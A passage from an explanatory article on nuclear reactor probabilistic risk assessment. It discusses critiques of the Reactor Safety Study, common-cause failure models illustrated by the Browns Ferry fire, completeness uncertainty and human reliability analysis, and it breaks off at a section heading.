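The group still recommended drawing the trees when the data were too poor to support a credible probability. Analysts can use them to map how an accident could unfold and to find weak points such as Surry's two valves. The group wanted analysts who lacked good data to state the limits of their knowledge, and it didn't want anyone to press them for any number other than an upper or lower bound.

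A bound can be enough for a decision. Suppose a disturbance occurs once in ten years and the analyst knows only that the safety system fails at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The resulting accident then happens at most 10 times per million reactor-years. If that is tolerable, a regulator doesn't need a best estimate. But the bounds have to be reasonably close together, and the analyst has to carry them through the rest of the calculation.

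### The Commission's response

In a policy statement of 18 January 1979, the Commission accepted the group's findings and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and said it did not regard the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk as reliable. In 1975 it had praised the study as an "objective and meaningful estimate" of that risk.

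The statement also supported wider use of PRA in regulatory decisions. Under the instructions Hendrie enclosed, staff could use PRA to compare the importance of different accidents, provided the accidents were similar enough that gaps in the data would not distort the comparison. Staff could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone comparing reactors with other hazards had to mention the wide uncertainty and how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience has shown. The Commission also ordered a review of past licensing decisions to see how much they had relied on the study.

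Both sides claimed some support from this. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the industry could no longer say reactors were proven safe. He thought the uncertainty was now too large for anyone to rule out that they were unsafe, though he conceded that they might be safe. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, replied that the industry had always relied on engineering standards and backup systems for safety and had not relaxed them because of the study.

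### The industry's reply

In June 1979 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which did research for the electricity companies, published a reply arguing that the study's figures could not be much too low and were probably much too high. EPRI agreed with most of the review, including its criticisms of smoothing and of common-cause failures, and agreed that the stated uncertainty was too small. But it thought one could tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

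*Probabilistic Safety Analysis V* (Erdmann, Kelly and colleagues, 1979) summarises the calculation. EPRI's analysts had earlier listed 27 matters they thought the draft study treated inadequately, and estimated the effect of each one they could quantify. Three adjustments lowered the median probability of a core melt by a combined factor of 12: a factor of 2 for learning from experience, 3 for the behaviour of operators, and 2 for the location of pipe breaks and for steam explosions. Two more adjustments widened the range, by a factor of 3 for extending the results from two plants to 100 and for evacuation, and by a factor of 10 for inconsistencies in the analysis. Combining these two with the original error factor of 5, by the rule for multiplying log-normal quantities, gives an error factor of about 20.

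The median would then be about 4 core melts per million reactor-years, with a range from 0.2 to 83. The top of that range is well below 250, the upper bound that an error factor of 5 gives for the original estimate. In a separate argument based on when the country's reactors were due to start operating, the analysts tentatively concluded that if the study's estimate was too low, it was by a factor of less than 4.

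According to the abstract of EPRI's reply, the study's mean was 12 times too high, but Erdmann and colleagues apply the factor of 12 to the median. This matters because the reply also widens the range. A median of 4.2 with an error factor of 20 has a mean of about 22, compared with the original mean of 81. So even on the industry's own figures, the expected number of core melts falls by a factor of less than four, rather than 12.

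The analysts knew the study well, since most of their project's original members had worked on it, but the factor of 12 rests largely on their judgment. Lewis's group, which included Walter Loewenstein of EPRI, had considered many of the same sources of pessimism and decided that it could not weigh them against the errors that made the study too optimistic. The industry's calculation covers only the items on its list and leaves out sabotage, which the analysts could not quantify. An accident that both the study and the list had missed would add to the true chance of a core melt without changing the calculation.

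## How do shared causes upset the multiplication of probabilities?

The review group and the electricity industry agreed that the Reactor Safety Study had handled common-cause failures badly. To show why such failures matter, Lewis and colleagues give the example of an accident that needs three independent events. If each event has a probability of one in 100, the accident has a probability of one in a million.

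A shared cause can make this estimate far too low. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance of a fire that would cause all three events. The probability of the accident is then slightly more than one in 10,000, about 100 times higher than the estimate from multiplication. Engineers who counted each event separately could easily miss this, because the fire would cause only one in 100 occurrences of each event.

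### Shared parts that a tree can show

Trees handle some shared causes exactly, such as the loss of electricity in the event tree for a large pipe break. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) explains how Rasmussen's team dealt with parts that systems share. The team used an AND gate to join the fault trees of all the systems that fail in an accident sequence, then used Boolean algebra (the algebra of AND and OR) to find any single failure that would disable several systems.

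For example, suppose two cooling systems have a pump each but draw their water through the same valve. Each pump fails once in 100 times and the valve once in 1,000. Taken alone, each system has a failure probability of about 0.011, and multiplying the two gives 0.00012. But the minimal cut sets for losing both systems are the valve alone and the two pumps together, so the correct probability is

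0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011,

which is nine times higher.

This works if the analyst knows that both systems use the valve. Other shared causes don't appear on a plant's drawings. Two pumps may contain the same defective part, the same technician may have adjusted both wrongly, or one fire may damage the control cables of both.

### A candle at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, midway between the draft and final versions of the Reactor Safety Study, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama while two of its boiling-water reactors were running. Their control cables passed through a cable spreading room, which *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) places directly below their shared control room.

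The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), sent to plant owners 12 days later, describes how the fire started. Workers had opened a sealed hole in the wall between the cable spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building to add cables. They put in a temporary seal and were checking it for air leaks with a candle when the seal caught fire. A Commission fact sheet identifies the material as polyurethane. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher in the spreading room than in the reactor building, so a draught drew the flames through the hole and into the reactor building.

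The workers tried to put the fire out where it had started. It spread only a few feet on their side of the wall, and they apparently did not realise that it was also burning on the other side. By the time anyone noticed, it had damaged control cables for both reactors. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours. Portable carbon dioxide extinguishers did not put the fire out, but water hoses did. The fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency cooling systems and many of Unit 2's.

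The plant had two separate divisions of safety equipment so that one could work if the other failed. Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits in both divisions were failing and control panel lights were giving false indications. Lewis and colleagues found that the plant had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, which were meant to stop a fire in one cable tray from disabling both a system and its backup.

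The operators shut down the Unit 1 reactor by hand, but its fuel still needed cooling. An event tree by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows what happened next. The electrical boards supplying the cooling systems failed. The valves on the main steam lines then closed automatically, so steam could no longer leave the reactor by its normal route. The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure, which allowed a condensate booster pump to push water into the reactor. The pump was part of the plant's ordinary water supply, not an emergency system.

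The improvised cooling depended on keeping the pressure low. Seven of the eleven relief valves failed early in the fire. The other four lasted about five and a half hours, then failed closed as well. The pressure rose too high for the booster pump to get water in. That left only a pump for the control rod drives, which was too small to keep the fuel covered for long. Workers got relief valves operating again in time, the booster pump resumed, and the operators eventually started the normal cooling system for a shut-down reactor.

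Unit 2 was in less danger. A separate cooling system supplied it with water for the first hour, and once the operators lowered the pressure, they could use its normal shutdown cooling.

Lewis and colleagues called the fire the most serious accident at an American commercial water-cooled reactor up to that time. They thought the staff should have used water on it sooner, but credited them with saving the reactor. A tree drawn in advance would probably have counted Unit 1's cooling as lost once the emergency systems failed. The fire therefore showed that an analyst can underestimate both shared causes and how well staff can respond to them.

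### One chance in 300

Rasmussen's team had thought about large electrical fires before the draft came out but had not calculated their risk. They judged that a fire near the cable spreading room was fairly unlikely, that firefighting would limit it, and that even if the fire spread, the separation between cables would probably prevent a large release of radioactivity. After the Browns Ferry fire, the Environmental Protection Agency urged them to examine common-cause failures more thoroughly, and they added a calculation to the final report.

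The Reactor Safety Study estimated a one in 300 chance that the Browns Ferry fire, once it had started, would have led to a core melt. It put the risk from such fires at Browns Ferry at about 10 core melts per million reactor-years, a fifth of the 50 per million it had estimated for all other causes. A one in 300 chance per fire and 10 core melts per million reactor-years imply that a fire on this scale happens about once in 330 reactor-years, which is plausible given that one had happened in the first few hundred. The study argued that this added risk fell within its stated uncertainty and did not affect its conclusions, provided the fire was typical of large electrical fires at nuclear plants.

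The one in 300 is much harder to defend. To calculate it, the team had to ask how else the accident could have gone, and they treated the times at which equipment failed, or at which workers repaired it, as random. For the last four relief valves, they used an exponential model:

**P(failure by time t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)**

Here T is the average time to failure. The team set T at five and a half hours, the only failure time they had observed. When t equals T, the formula gives 1 − 1/e, so the valves had a 63 percent chance of failing earlier than they did. An earlier failure would have been more dangerous because the fuel was then producing more heat and boiling the water away faster.

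An exponential model suits a component that is equally likely to fail in any minute, however long it has been working. The relief valves failed because the operators had opened them so often that the tank of compressed air that powered them ran out. Lewis and colleagues compared this to a car that has gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol. The exponential formula would give it about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank. To work out how much earlier the valves could have failed, the team needed to know how much air each opening used and how many openings the operators might have needed. All four valves depended on the same tank, so they also had a shared cause of failure.

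Models of repair times had a similar problem. Under an exponential model, a repair is more likely to end in its first minute than in any later minute, but any real repair takes some minimum time.

The group also distrusted the phrase "near miss". A meteorite that lands within 100 yards of someone is a near miss because it lands at random, but a car that passes five feet away in the opposite lane usually isn't, because its driver is steering it. Lewis and colleagues found few truly random elements in the Browns Ferry fire and declined to say whether one in 300 was more accurate than other people's estimates.

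Without a reliable figure for the chance that a fire would lead to a core melt, nobody could show that fires added little to the total. If that chance had been one in 30, the same rate of fires would have caused 100 core melts per million reactor-years, twice as many as all the other causes in the study combined.

### Three control rods

Rasmussen's team used a formula called the square-root bounding model for some common-cause failures. Lewis and colleagues thought it had caused more uproar than any other probability question in the study, though it was no more important to the results than many others. The formula was precise enough for critics to prove it wrong, whereas most of the other disputes were matters of judgment.

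The best-known case concerns the control rods of a boiling-water reactor, which stop the chain reaction when they go into the core. The team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail. They had data for a single rod, which gave a failure probability of one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. They then made two calculations:

- If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹².
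- If one rod's failure means that all three fail in 1 percent of cases, the probability is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

The team took these as lower and upper bounds and assumed that the true value had a log-normal distribution centred between them. The middle of a log-normal range is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of its ends:

**√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹**

So the team's estimate was one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think the two bounds were equally far from the truth, or that the distribution was log-normal. With a normal distribution, the midpoint would be the arithmetic mean of the bounds, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the team's estimate.

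The group had no objection to combining two models. An analyst can give each model a probability of being right, multiply it by the failure probability the model produces, and add the results. For the control rods, write q for the probability that the second model is right:

**P(all three fail) = (1 − q) × 10⁻¹² + q × 10⁻⁶**

This formula gives 10⁻⁹ only if q is about 0.001, which means the analyst must be 99.9 percent sure that the rods fail independently. An analyst who is only 99 percent sure gets 10⁻⁸, ten times the study's figure. When one model gives a far higher probability than another, the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to the higher one, and taking a square root hides that choice of weight.

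The geometric mean also isn't the expected value. If 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ are the ends of a 90 percent log-normal range, the error factor is 1,000 and the mean is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the upper end of the range.

Lewis and colleagues preferred a later analysis by the Commission's staff, which started from an actual failure. A test at an American-designed boiling-water reactor in Germany had found the whole shutdown system inoperable. One failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience gives a rate of 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a failed system would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the probability of finding it failed when needed is

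0.0015 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006.

This is four to five times higher than the study's estimate for the shutdown system. A rate calculated from a single failure is very uncertain, but it includes the effect of any shared causes present in those 659 reactor-years, even ones nobody had thought of.

### Generators that fail together

Analysts can build a shared cause into the calculation with the beta-factor model. They divide each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables every copy. Beta, written β, is the fraction in the second group. If Q is a component's total probability of failure, the two parts are

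**failure on its own: (1 − β)Q**

**failure of all copies together: βQ**

Two components both fail if a shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail on its own. Adding these, with the usual small overstatement, gives

**P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²**

This is Q² when β is 0, as for independent failures, and Q when β is 1, because the second component then provides no protection.

In the invented plant from the first section, each backup generator fails 5 percent of the time, and the chance that both fail independently is 0.0025. If β is 0.1, so that a tenth of a generator's failures have a cause that disables both, then

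0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.005 + 0.002025 = 0.007025.

The switchgear adds 0.0005 as before, so backup power fails with a probability of about 0.0075. The grid still fails 0.1 times a year, and crews still miss the deadline for restoring power in 20 percent of cases:

0.1 × 0.0075 × 0.2 = 0.00015

Core damage therefore occurs about once in 6,600 reactor-years, compared with once in 16,700 if the generators failed independently, even though the individual failure rates are the same in both cases.

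The effect is much larger for reliable components. If each generator fails once in 1,000 times, multiplication gives a one in a million chance that both fail. With β still at 0.1, the probability is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

| Each generator fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with β = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 | 2.8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
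| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 times |

For small values of Q, the increase is a factor of roughly β divided by Q, so an analyst who leaves out common causes makes the largest proportional error when the calculated probability is lowest.

Adding a third generator also helps less than it would if failures were independent. If each generator fails 5 percent of the time, the probability that three independent generators all fail is 0.000125, a twentieth of the probability for two. With β at 0.1, the third generator lowers the probability that all fail only from 0.0070 to 0.0051. Adding more identical generators cannot bring it below 0.005, the probability of the shared cause.

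### When a shared cause spares some of the copies

The beta-factor model has an obvious weakness when a plant has three or more copies, because a shared cause may disable two generators and leave the third working. The multiple-Greek-letter model allows for this. Here β is the chance that a component's failure has a cause that disables at least one other copy. Gamma, γ, is the chance that such a cause reaches a third copy as well, and delta does the same for a fourth. For three components:

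**one particular component fails alone: (1 − β)Q**

**one particular pair fails together: ½β(1 − γ)Q**

**all three fail together: βγQ**

The factor of one half is there because each component belongs to two pairs. With Q at 0.05, β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, the probability that a shared cause disables all three generators is 0.0025. Other combinations, such as a pair failing together while the third fails on its own, bring the total probability of losing all three to about 0.0028. If these values are right, the beta-factor model's estimate of 0.0051 was too high by nearly a factor of two.

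The alpha-factor model describes the same possibilities in a way that fits the records better. Alpha-one is the fraction of failure events that involve one component, alpha-two the fraction that involve two, and so on. Suppose a database has 100 failure events from plants with three generators:

| Generators that failed | Events | Fraction of events | Generator failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 0.95 | 95 |
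| Two | 3 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Three | 2 | 0.02 | 6 |

The fractions are the three alphas. The last column gives the Greek letters. Of the 107 generator failures, 12 had a shared cause, so β is 0.11. Of those 12, 6 occurred in triple failures, so γ is 0.5.

The two models give the same central estimate here but differ in how they represent its uncertainty. Only two triple events happened, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate by about half. Counting events makes it easier to see how little evidence there is, because an analyst who counts generator failures has six from those two events and might treat them as independent observations.

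Common-cause failures are too rare for analysts to estimate these fractions from one plant's history, so they pool reports from many plants. American regulators keep a database of them, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs an international data exchange. Analysts must use judgment in counting each case. If one generator fails a test because of a wrongly set relay, and a second has the same wrong setting but hasn't failed yet, an analyst may count the case as half a single failure and half a double one.

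Analysts also have to decide whether an event at one plant could happen at another. Owners usually fix the cause of a failure once they find it, which is an argument for leaving the event out of the count. But if analysts left out every event whose cause had been fixed, few would remain, and β would fall towards zero even if new shared causes kept appearing. The value of β always depends partly on these decisions as well as on the recorded failures.

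### Two components with one unknown failure rate

Multiplication can also go wrong when no physical cause links the components. Suppose a plant buys two valves of the same type, and the engineers think it equally likely that such valves fail once in 10 times or once in 100. The average failure probability is 0.055, and squaring it gives 0.0030 for both valves failing. But both fail with a probability of 0.01 if the rate is one in 10, and 0.0001 if it is one in 100, so the correct probability is the average of those two, 0.0051.

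The answer is higher because one valve's failure tells the engineers something about the other. After the first one fails, they have reason to think that both valves are the unreliable kind. In general, for an uncertain failure rate p,

**mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p**

The variance measures how widely the possible values spread, and it is zero only if the rate is known exactly. So the average of the squares exceeds the square of the average whenever the rate is uncertain.

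For a log-normal distribution with median m, where σ is again the standard deviation of the logarithm,

**(mean of p)² = m² × e^(σ²)**

**mean of p² = m² × e^(2σ²)**

and the ratio between them is e^(σ²). Take a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, which is typical of the failure rates in the Reactor Safety Study. Then σ is ln 10 ÷ 1.645, or 1.40, and the ratio is about 7.

| Calculation for two components | Probability that both fail |
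|---|---|
| Square of the median | 0.000001 |
| Square of the mean | 0.000007 |
| Mean of the square | 0.00005 |

Multiplying the medians would give a fiftieth of the correct expected value. For three components with the same unknown rate, even multiplying the means gives only about 1/360 of the correct value.

A computer simulation can account for shared uncertainty about a failure rate if, in each run, it picks one rate and uses it for every component of the same type. If it picks a separate rate for each component, it treats the engineers' uncertainty about one valve as unrelated to their uncertainty about an identical one, and the average probability that both fail comes out too low.

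More testing reduces this effect because it narrows the range of possible failure rates, but it doesn't reduce β in the same way. Engineers could know exactly how often each generator fails and still lose both to one batch of bad fuel. A calculation may therefore need to correct for both shared causes of failure and uncertainty about the failure rates.

### Fires, floods and unlike parts

The beta-factor model and its successors apply to groups of similar components, such as generators or pumps. The Browns Ferry fire disabled pumps, valves and instruments together, in two reactors, because their cables ran close to one another. Data on generator failures can't provide a β for such a fire, so an analyst has to treat it as an initiating event and work out which cables pass through each room. Earthquakes and floods need the same treatment, as the Fukushima accident showed in 2011. Dependence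 between human errors also needs separate analysis, which has its own methods.

Lewis and colleagues doubted that analysts could ever show they had found all the common causes. They thought the main protection had to be guarding against the events that trigger common-cause failures. Engineers can list most of these events: fires, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions and flying debris, massive electrical failures, human errors, floods and storms. If a plant is well defended against each of these, and an analyst can put an upper limit on the remaining risk, it matters less whether the formula for common-cause failures is exactly right.

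The group also saw a danger in how Rasmussen's team had chosen which accidents to analyse. The team had included common causes, but only in sequences that ordinary analysis had already given an appreciable chance of ending in a core melt. A sequence that needs four separate failures looks negligible if the analyst multiplies four small probabilities, so the analyst may drop it before checking whether one fire could cause all four.

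## How much risk lies in accidents the trees leave out?

A risk model is incomplete when it omits accident sequences that add materially to the risk. Analysts may drop a sequence before checking whether its failures share a cause, miss a combination of failures that spans several trees, or never think of an accident at all.

Lewis and colleagues thought a real plant might have billions of possible paths from a first failure to a final outcome, and Rasmussen's team analysed relatively few. The review group saw little point in objecting that such an analysis is necessarily incomplete, because nobody claims it is complete. It considered an omission significant only if including it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. To double the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, the missing accidents would have to add another 50 core melts per million reactor-years.

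### Accidents dropped and accidents never imagined

Rasmussen's team deliberately discarded many sequences as too improbable to matter. Even if each was negligible, together they could add up. For example, 5,000 discarded sequences that each happen about once in 100 million reactor-years would add 50 core melts per million reactor-years. The team claimed that its discarded sequences contributed little in total. The review group had no reason to doubt this but had not checked it independently.

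Other accidents need failures from several event trees at once, without a shared cause such as an earthquake. The group concluded that the method could in principle handle these. The study had found some important examples, and a tree that joins parts of other trees works like any other tree. But someone has to think of the combination before they can draw the tree.

The team had also considered some hazards and judged them too small to matter. After reading the outside comments, Lewis's group was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study had concluded. Critics can redo the calculation for hazards like these, but not for an accident that no one has imagined.

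### Can experience put a limit on what is missing?

Some of the review group argued that unidentified accidents would add at most a small multiple of the study's estimate, less than ten times. In the three years since the final report, analysts had recalculated several sequences, but nobody had found a new one that would double or triple the total. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years. If the study had missed large risks, there should have been precursors by then, meaning real events that complete part of an accident sequence without reaching the accident. The group knew of none, with the possible exception of the Browns Ferry fire.

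The lack of core melts in 300 reactor-years is weak evidence by itself. Even if accidents missing from the trees caused 500 core melts per million reactor-years, ten times the study's estimate, the chance of seeing none of those melts in that time would be about 86 percent.

Precursors are better evidence because they happen more often. If only one in 50 of these missing sequences, once begun, went all the way to a core melt, seven or eight would have begun in 300 reactor-years, and the chance that none had would be less than one in 1,000. But this only helps if people recognise precursors, and the first half of an accident nobody has thought of looks like an ordinary malfunction. The group acknowledged that precursors might have occurred unrecognised, and some members had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

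Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, dissented in a footnote. He doubted that the method could give high confidence, for something as complex as a nuclear plant, that the chance of a core melt from known and unknown accidents was well below the limit set by operating experience. The record of 300 reactor-years without a core melt was enough to rule out rates above about one in 100 per reactor-year, at 95 percent confidence. The study's estimate was 200 times lower.

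Von Hippel's doubt doesn't depend on showing that an important accident is missing. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that nothing important is missing, but sees a 10 percent chance of an omitted accident that would add 500 core melts per million reactor-years. The expected rate is then

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 550 = 100 per million,

twice the calculated rate. To be highly confident in a very low total, the analyst has to be even more confident that the list of accidents is complete, and nothing inside the trees can supply that confidence.

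For some technologies, a count of past disasters can help show how much risk a fault tree leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that about one in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled. That count includes every cause of failure, whether or not an engineer had thought of it. If a fault tree for an ordinary new dam gave a probability of one in 100,000, there would be good reason to suspect that the tree was missing something. In 1978 there was no such count for core melts at commercial reactors.

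### A flood that nobody modelled

Leaving out an accident sequence always makes the estimated total risk too low, because the total is a sum and the missing term is positive. But the estimate becomes too high if it leaves out a chance of rescue, because that amounts to assuming the crews will certainly fail.

In the invented plant with two generators, grid failures lead to core damage 60 times per million reactor-years. Suppose the plant stands beside a river, and a flood damages the core once in 2,000 years, or 500 times per million reactor-years, but the analyst has left the flood out. The table compares the flood with two changes to the grid-failure calculation, one allowing for shared causes of generator failure and the other for crews who save the core in half of the cases.

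| Treatment of grid failures | Core damage per million reactor-years, without the flood | With the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 60 | 560 |
| Generators share some causes of failure | 150 | 650 |
| Crews save the core half the time | 30 | 530 |

The true rate is more than nine times the original estimate. The flood also makes the rest of the analysis affect the true rate much less. Allowing for shared causes multiplies the calculated rate by 2.5 but raises the true rate by only 16 percent. Crews lower the true rate by only about 5 percent when they save the core after half of the grid failures. If they could also save it after half of the floods, core damage would still occur 280 times per million reactor-years, more than four times the original estimate.

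An analyst therefore can't assume that missing accidents and missing rescues roughly cancel out. They might, but only by luck.

### The car that would not start

Psychologists have tested how well people notice that something is missing from a fault tree. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed three groups of college students a tree for a familiar problem, a car that fails to start. One group saw six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. A seventh branch covered all other problems.

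The other two groups each saw a tree with only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". One tree left out starting, ignition and mischief, and the other left out battery, fuel and engine. All the students read a warning that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. They then estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures under "all other problems" and 39 percent under starting, ignition and mischief combined. Other students saw a tree without those three branches. If they had fully allowed for what was missing, they would have put 46.8 percent under "all other problems", but according to Slovic and colleagues, the share only doubled from 7.8 percent. The students assigned about four-fifths of the missing 39 percent to the three branches they could still see.

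In a second study, Fischhoff and colleagues got the same result, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. The researchers also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split into two.

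There are several possible explanations. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three:

- People may judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page comes to mind less easily. Psychologists call this availability.
- The categories may be ambiguous, so that people file a missing cause under one of the remaining branches.
- People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

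The last two would be fairly reasonable responses to the task and would make the original result less worrying. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and separately watched people come up with causes and sort them into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to the accuracy of such estimates, and that ambiguity sometimes made the problem worse.

Experts did somewhat better in a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but even they didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

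The participants in the car experiments were reading someone else's tree, whereas Rasmussen's team spent three years building its own, so the results don't show how much a team like that would miss. The results apply more directly to reviewers and officials who receive a finished analysis. Those readers also usually get less of a hint that something is missing than the students did. A reactor PRA adds up the listed sequences and has no branch for "all other accidents", which amounts to giving unlisted accidents a probability of zero.

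### Lists, screening and peer review

Engineers try to avoid omissions by working through lists of hazards such as fires, floods and earthquakes. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they ask how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. The car experiments suggest that these methods should help, because people gave the ignition system much more weight when they saw it on the page. Engineers using a list would almost certainly have caught the flood at the invented plant. But a list of single hazards leaves out combinations of hazards, and it can't include a hazard that nobody has recognised.

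Analysts have to set aside more items when the list is longer. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) describe how to do this for American reactors in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. Their report, written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), revises the NRC's 2009 guidance and was still the latest version in August 2026. They separate uncertainty about the values of inputs and about how to model events from "completeness uncertainty", which concerns what the model leaves out. Analysts first dismiss items that need no calculation, such as a tsunami at a plant far inland. They then use calculations to screen the remaining items, and assess the importance of any they can't dismiss.

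A numerical screen can use a deliberately pessimistic estimate. An analyst at the invented plant might assume that any flood above a certain height damages the core. If such floods happen at most once in a million years, they add at most one case of core damage per million reactor-years, and the analyst can safely leave them out.

It is hard to know how often the floods happen. If they come once in 2,000 years on average, a century of river records has a 95 percent chance of containing none. Small omissions can also add up here, as they could in the Reactor Safety Study. Twelve hazards that each add 5 cases per million would together double the invented plant's calculated rate of 60. Drouin and colleagues treat the uncertainty that screening creates as a form of completeness uncertainty.

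Screening also works only on items that somebody has listed. In a notice about the draft guidance, the NRC gave two examples of completeness uncertainty: phenomena that nobody has recognised, and known factors that analysts have no agreed method for including. Analysts can at least name the known factors and warn decision-makers about them.

Independent reviewers may spot what the original team missed, especially if they have worked at other plants. Lewis's group considered peer review the best way to make such a complex study technically credible. The NRC now endorses industry standards for PRAs, so reviewers can check an analysis against more than its own trees. If an owner's PRA follows the Commission's guide, the staff can concentrate on the main assumptions and on areas that peer reviewers have flagged, instead of reviewing the whole model in depth. But if the peer reviewers overlook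 an omission, as the mechanics' results suggest they easily can, the staff may have no reason to look for it either.

### Margins for accidents nobody listed

Engineers also build plants with spare strength and several layers of protection, some of which will help even in an accident nobody foresaw. In 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using PRA to supplement, rather than replace, its fixed safety requirements and its preference for layered protection.

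If a cautious designer had put the invented plant on higher ground, out of the flood's reach, the rate of core damage would be 60 cases per million reactor-years instead of 560, even if no analyst had considered flooding. The calculated rate, which omits flooding, would be 60 at either site. So margins can make a plant much safer without giving anyone more reason to believe the calculated rate, and nobody can calculate how much a margin reduces the risk of an accident that nobody has described. Margins also fail if one event disables several layers of protection at once, as the fire at Browns Ferry did.

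Drouin and colleagues recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action as part of dealing with completeness uncertainty. Monitoring works best for problems that show up often in minor forms. If 100 plants each had the invented plant's flood risk, and the floods were independent, one plant would suffer core damage about every 20 years. Operators would need to learn from smaller floods, because a large one would itself cause the accident.

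How much an omission matters also depends on the decision. Suppose the owner is considering an improvement that would halve the core damage caused by grid failures, from 60 to 30 cases per million reactor-years. If the improvement doesn't affect flooding, the calculated reduction of 30 is correct even though the model omits the flood. But the owner would believe the plant's risk had halved when it had fallen by only 5 percent, and might never consider spending the money on a flood wall.

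## Can a tree represent operators and attackers who respond to events?

The crews at the invented plant have appeared so far only as a probability, the 0.2 chance that they fail to restore power in time. Staff at a real plant can affect an accident in more ways than that. Lewis and colleagues listed four:

- They can start it, as the workers with the candle did at Browns Ferry.
- They can disable equipment beforehand without noticing, for example by leaving a valve closed after maintenance.
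- They can make it worse while trying to follow procedures, as operators later did at Three Mile Island.
- They can stop it, either by using the safety equipment as planned or by improvising.

Errors made before an accident are easy to include in the trees. A mistake that starts an accident adds to the frequency of an initiating event, and a valve mistakenly left closed is a basic event in a fault tree. Operators' actions during an accident are much harder to represent, because they depend on what the operators think is happening. An action may work only if taken within a few minutes, so the analyst has to know when things happen as well as whether they happen. An operator who has misunderstood the situation may also do something nobody planned for, and the tree will have no branch for it.

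For these reasons, Lewis and colleagues thought the Reactor Safety Study had quite likely given operators too little credit for controlling accidents. They also suspected that it had missed some accidents in which human error had serious consequences. They had no numbers for either effect.

None of the seven reviewers was a specialist in human error. The specialists they consulted thought the study's estimates were well done, given the poor data. But nobody had reviewed those estimates in depth, and the reviewers were surprised that so few outside critics had commented on them.

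### Estimating the chance of a mistake

Engineers call this work human reliability analysis. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain applied to reactors in the 1975 study. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes the method for other analysts to use.

The analyst breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and gives each step a base probability of error. The analyst then adjusts that probability for conditions such as stress, lack of time or a badly arranged control panel. For example, if the base probability of turning the wrong switch is 0.002 and the analyst judges that stress makes the mistake five times as likely, the adjusted probability is 0.01.

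The analyst also has to allow for dependence between errors. A technician who sets one valve wrongly because he misread the instructions will probably set the next one wrongly too. THERP has five levels of dependence: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. At zero dependence, the second error keeps its own probability, N. At complete dependence, it is certain to follow the first. For high dependence, the formula is

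**P(second error | first error) = (1 + N) ÷ 2**

When N is 0.01, this gives 0.505. If the first error also has a probability of 0.01, the probability of both is

0.01 × 0.505 = 0.00505,

or about one in 200. Treating the errors as independent would give one in 10,000, which is 50 times lower.

The formula is the average of N and 1, as if there were an even chance that the first error guarantees the second. The result therefore can't fall below one-half, however reliable the second step is by itself. If N were 0.001 instead of 0.01, a technician who made the first error would still make the second 50.05 percent of the time.

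The numbers behind the five levels had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts kept using the original formulas. The formulas also allow only for an error making further errors more likely, or a success making further successes more likely, which *Human Failure Event Dependence*, a paper on the method's limits, calls positive influence. They can't represent a mistake that alerts the crew and makes the next mistake less likely.

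### Fourteen crews in a simulator

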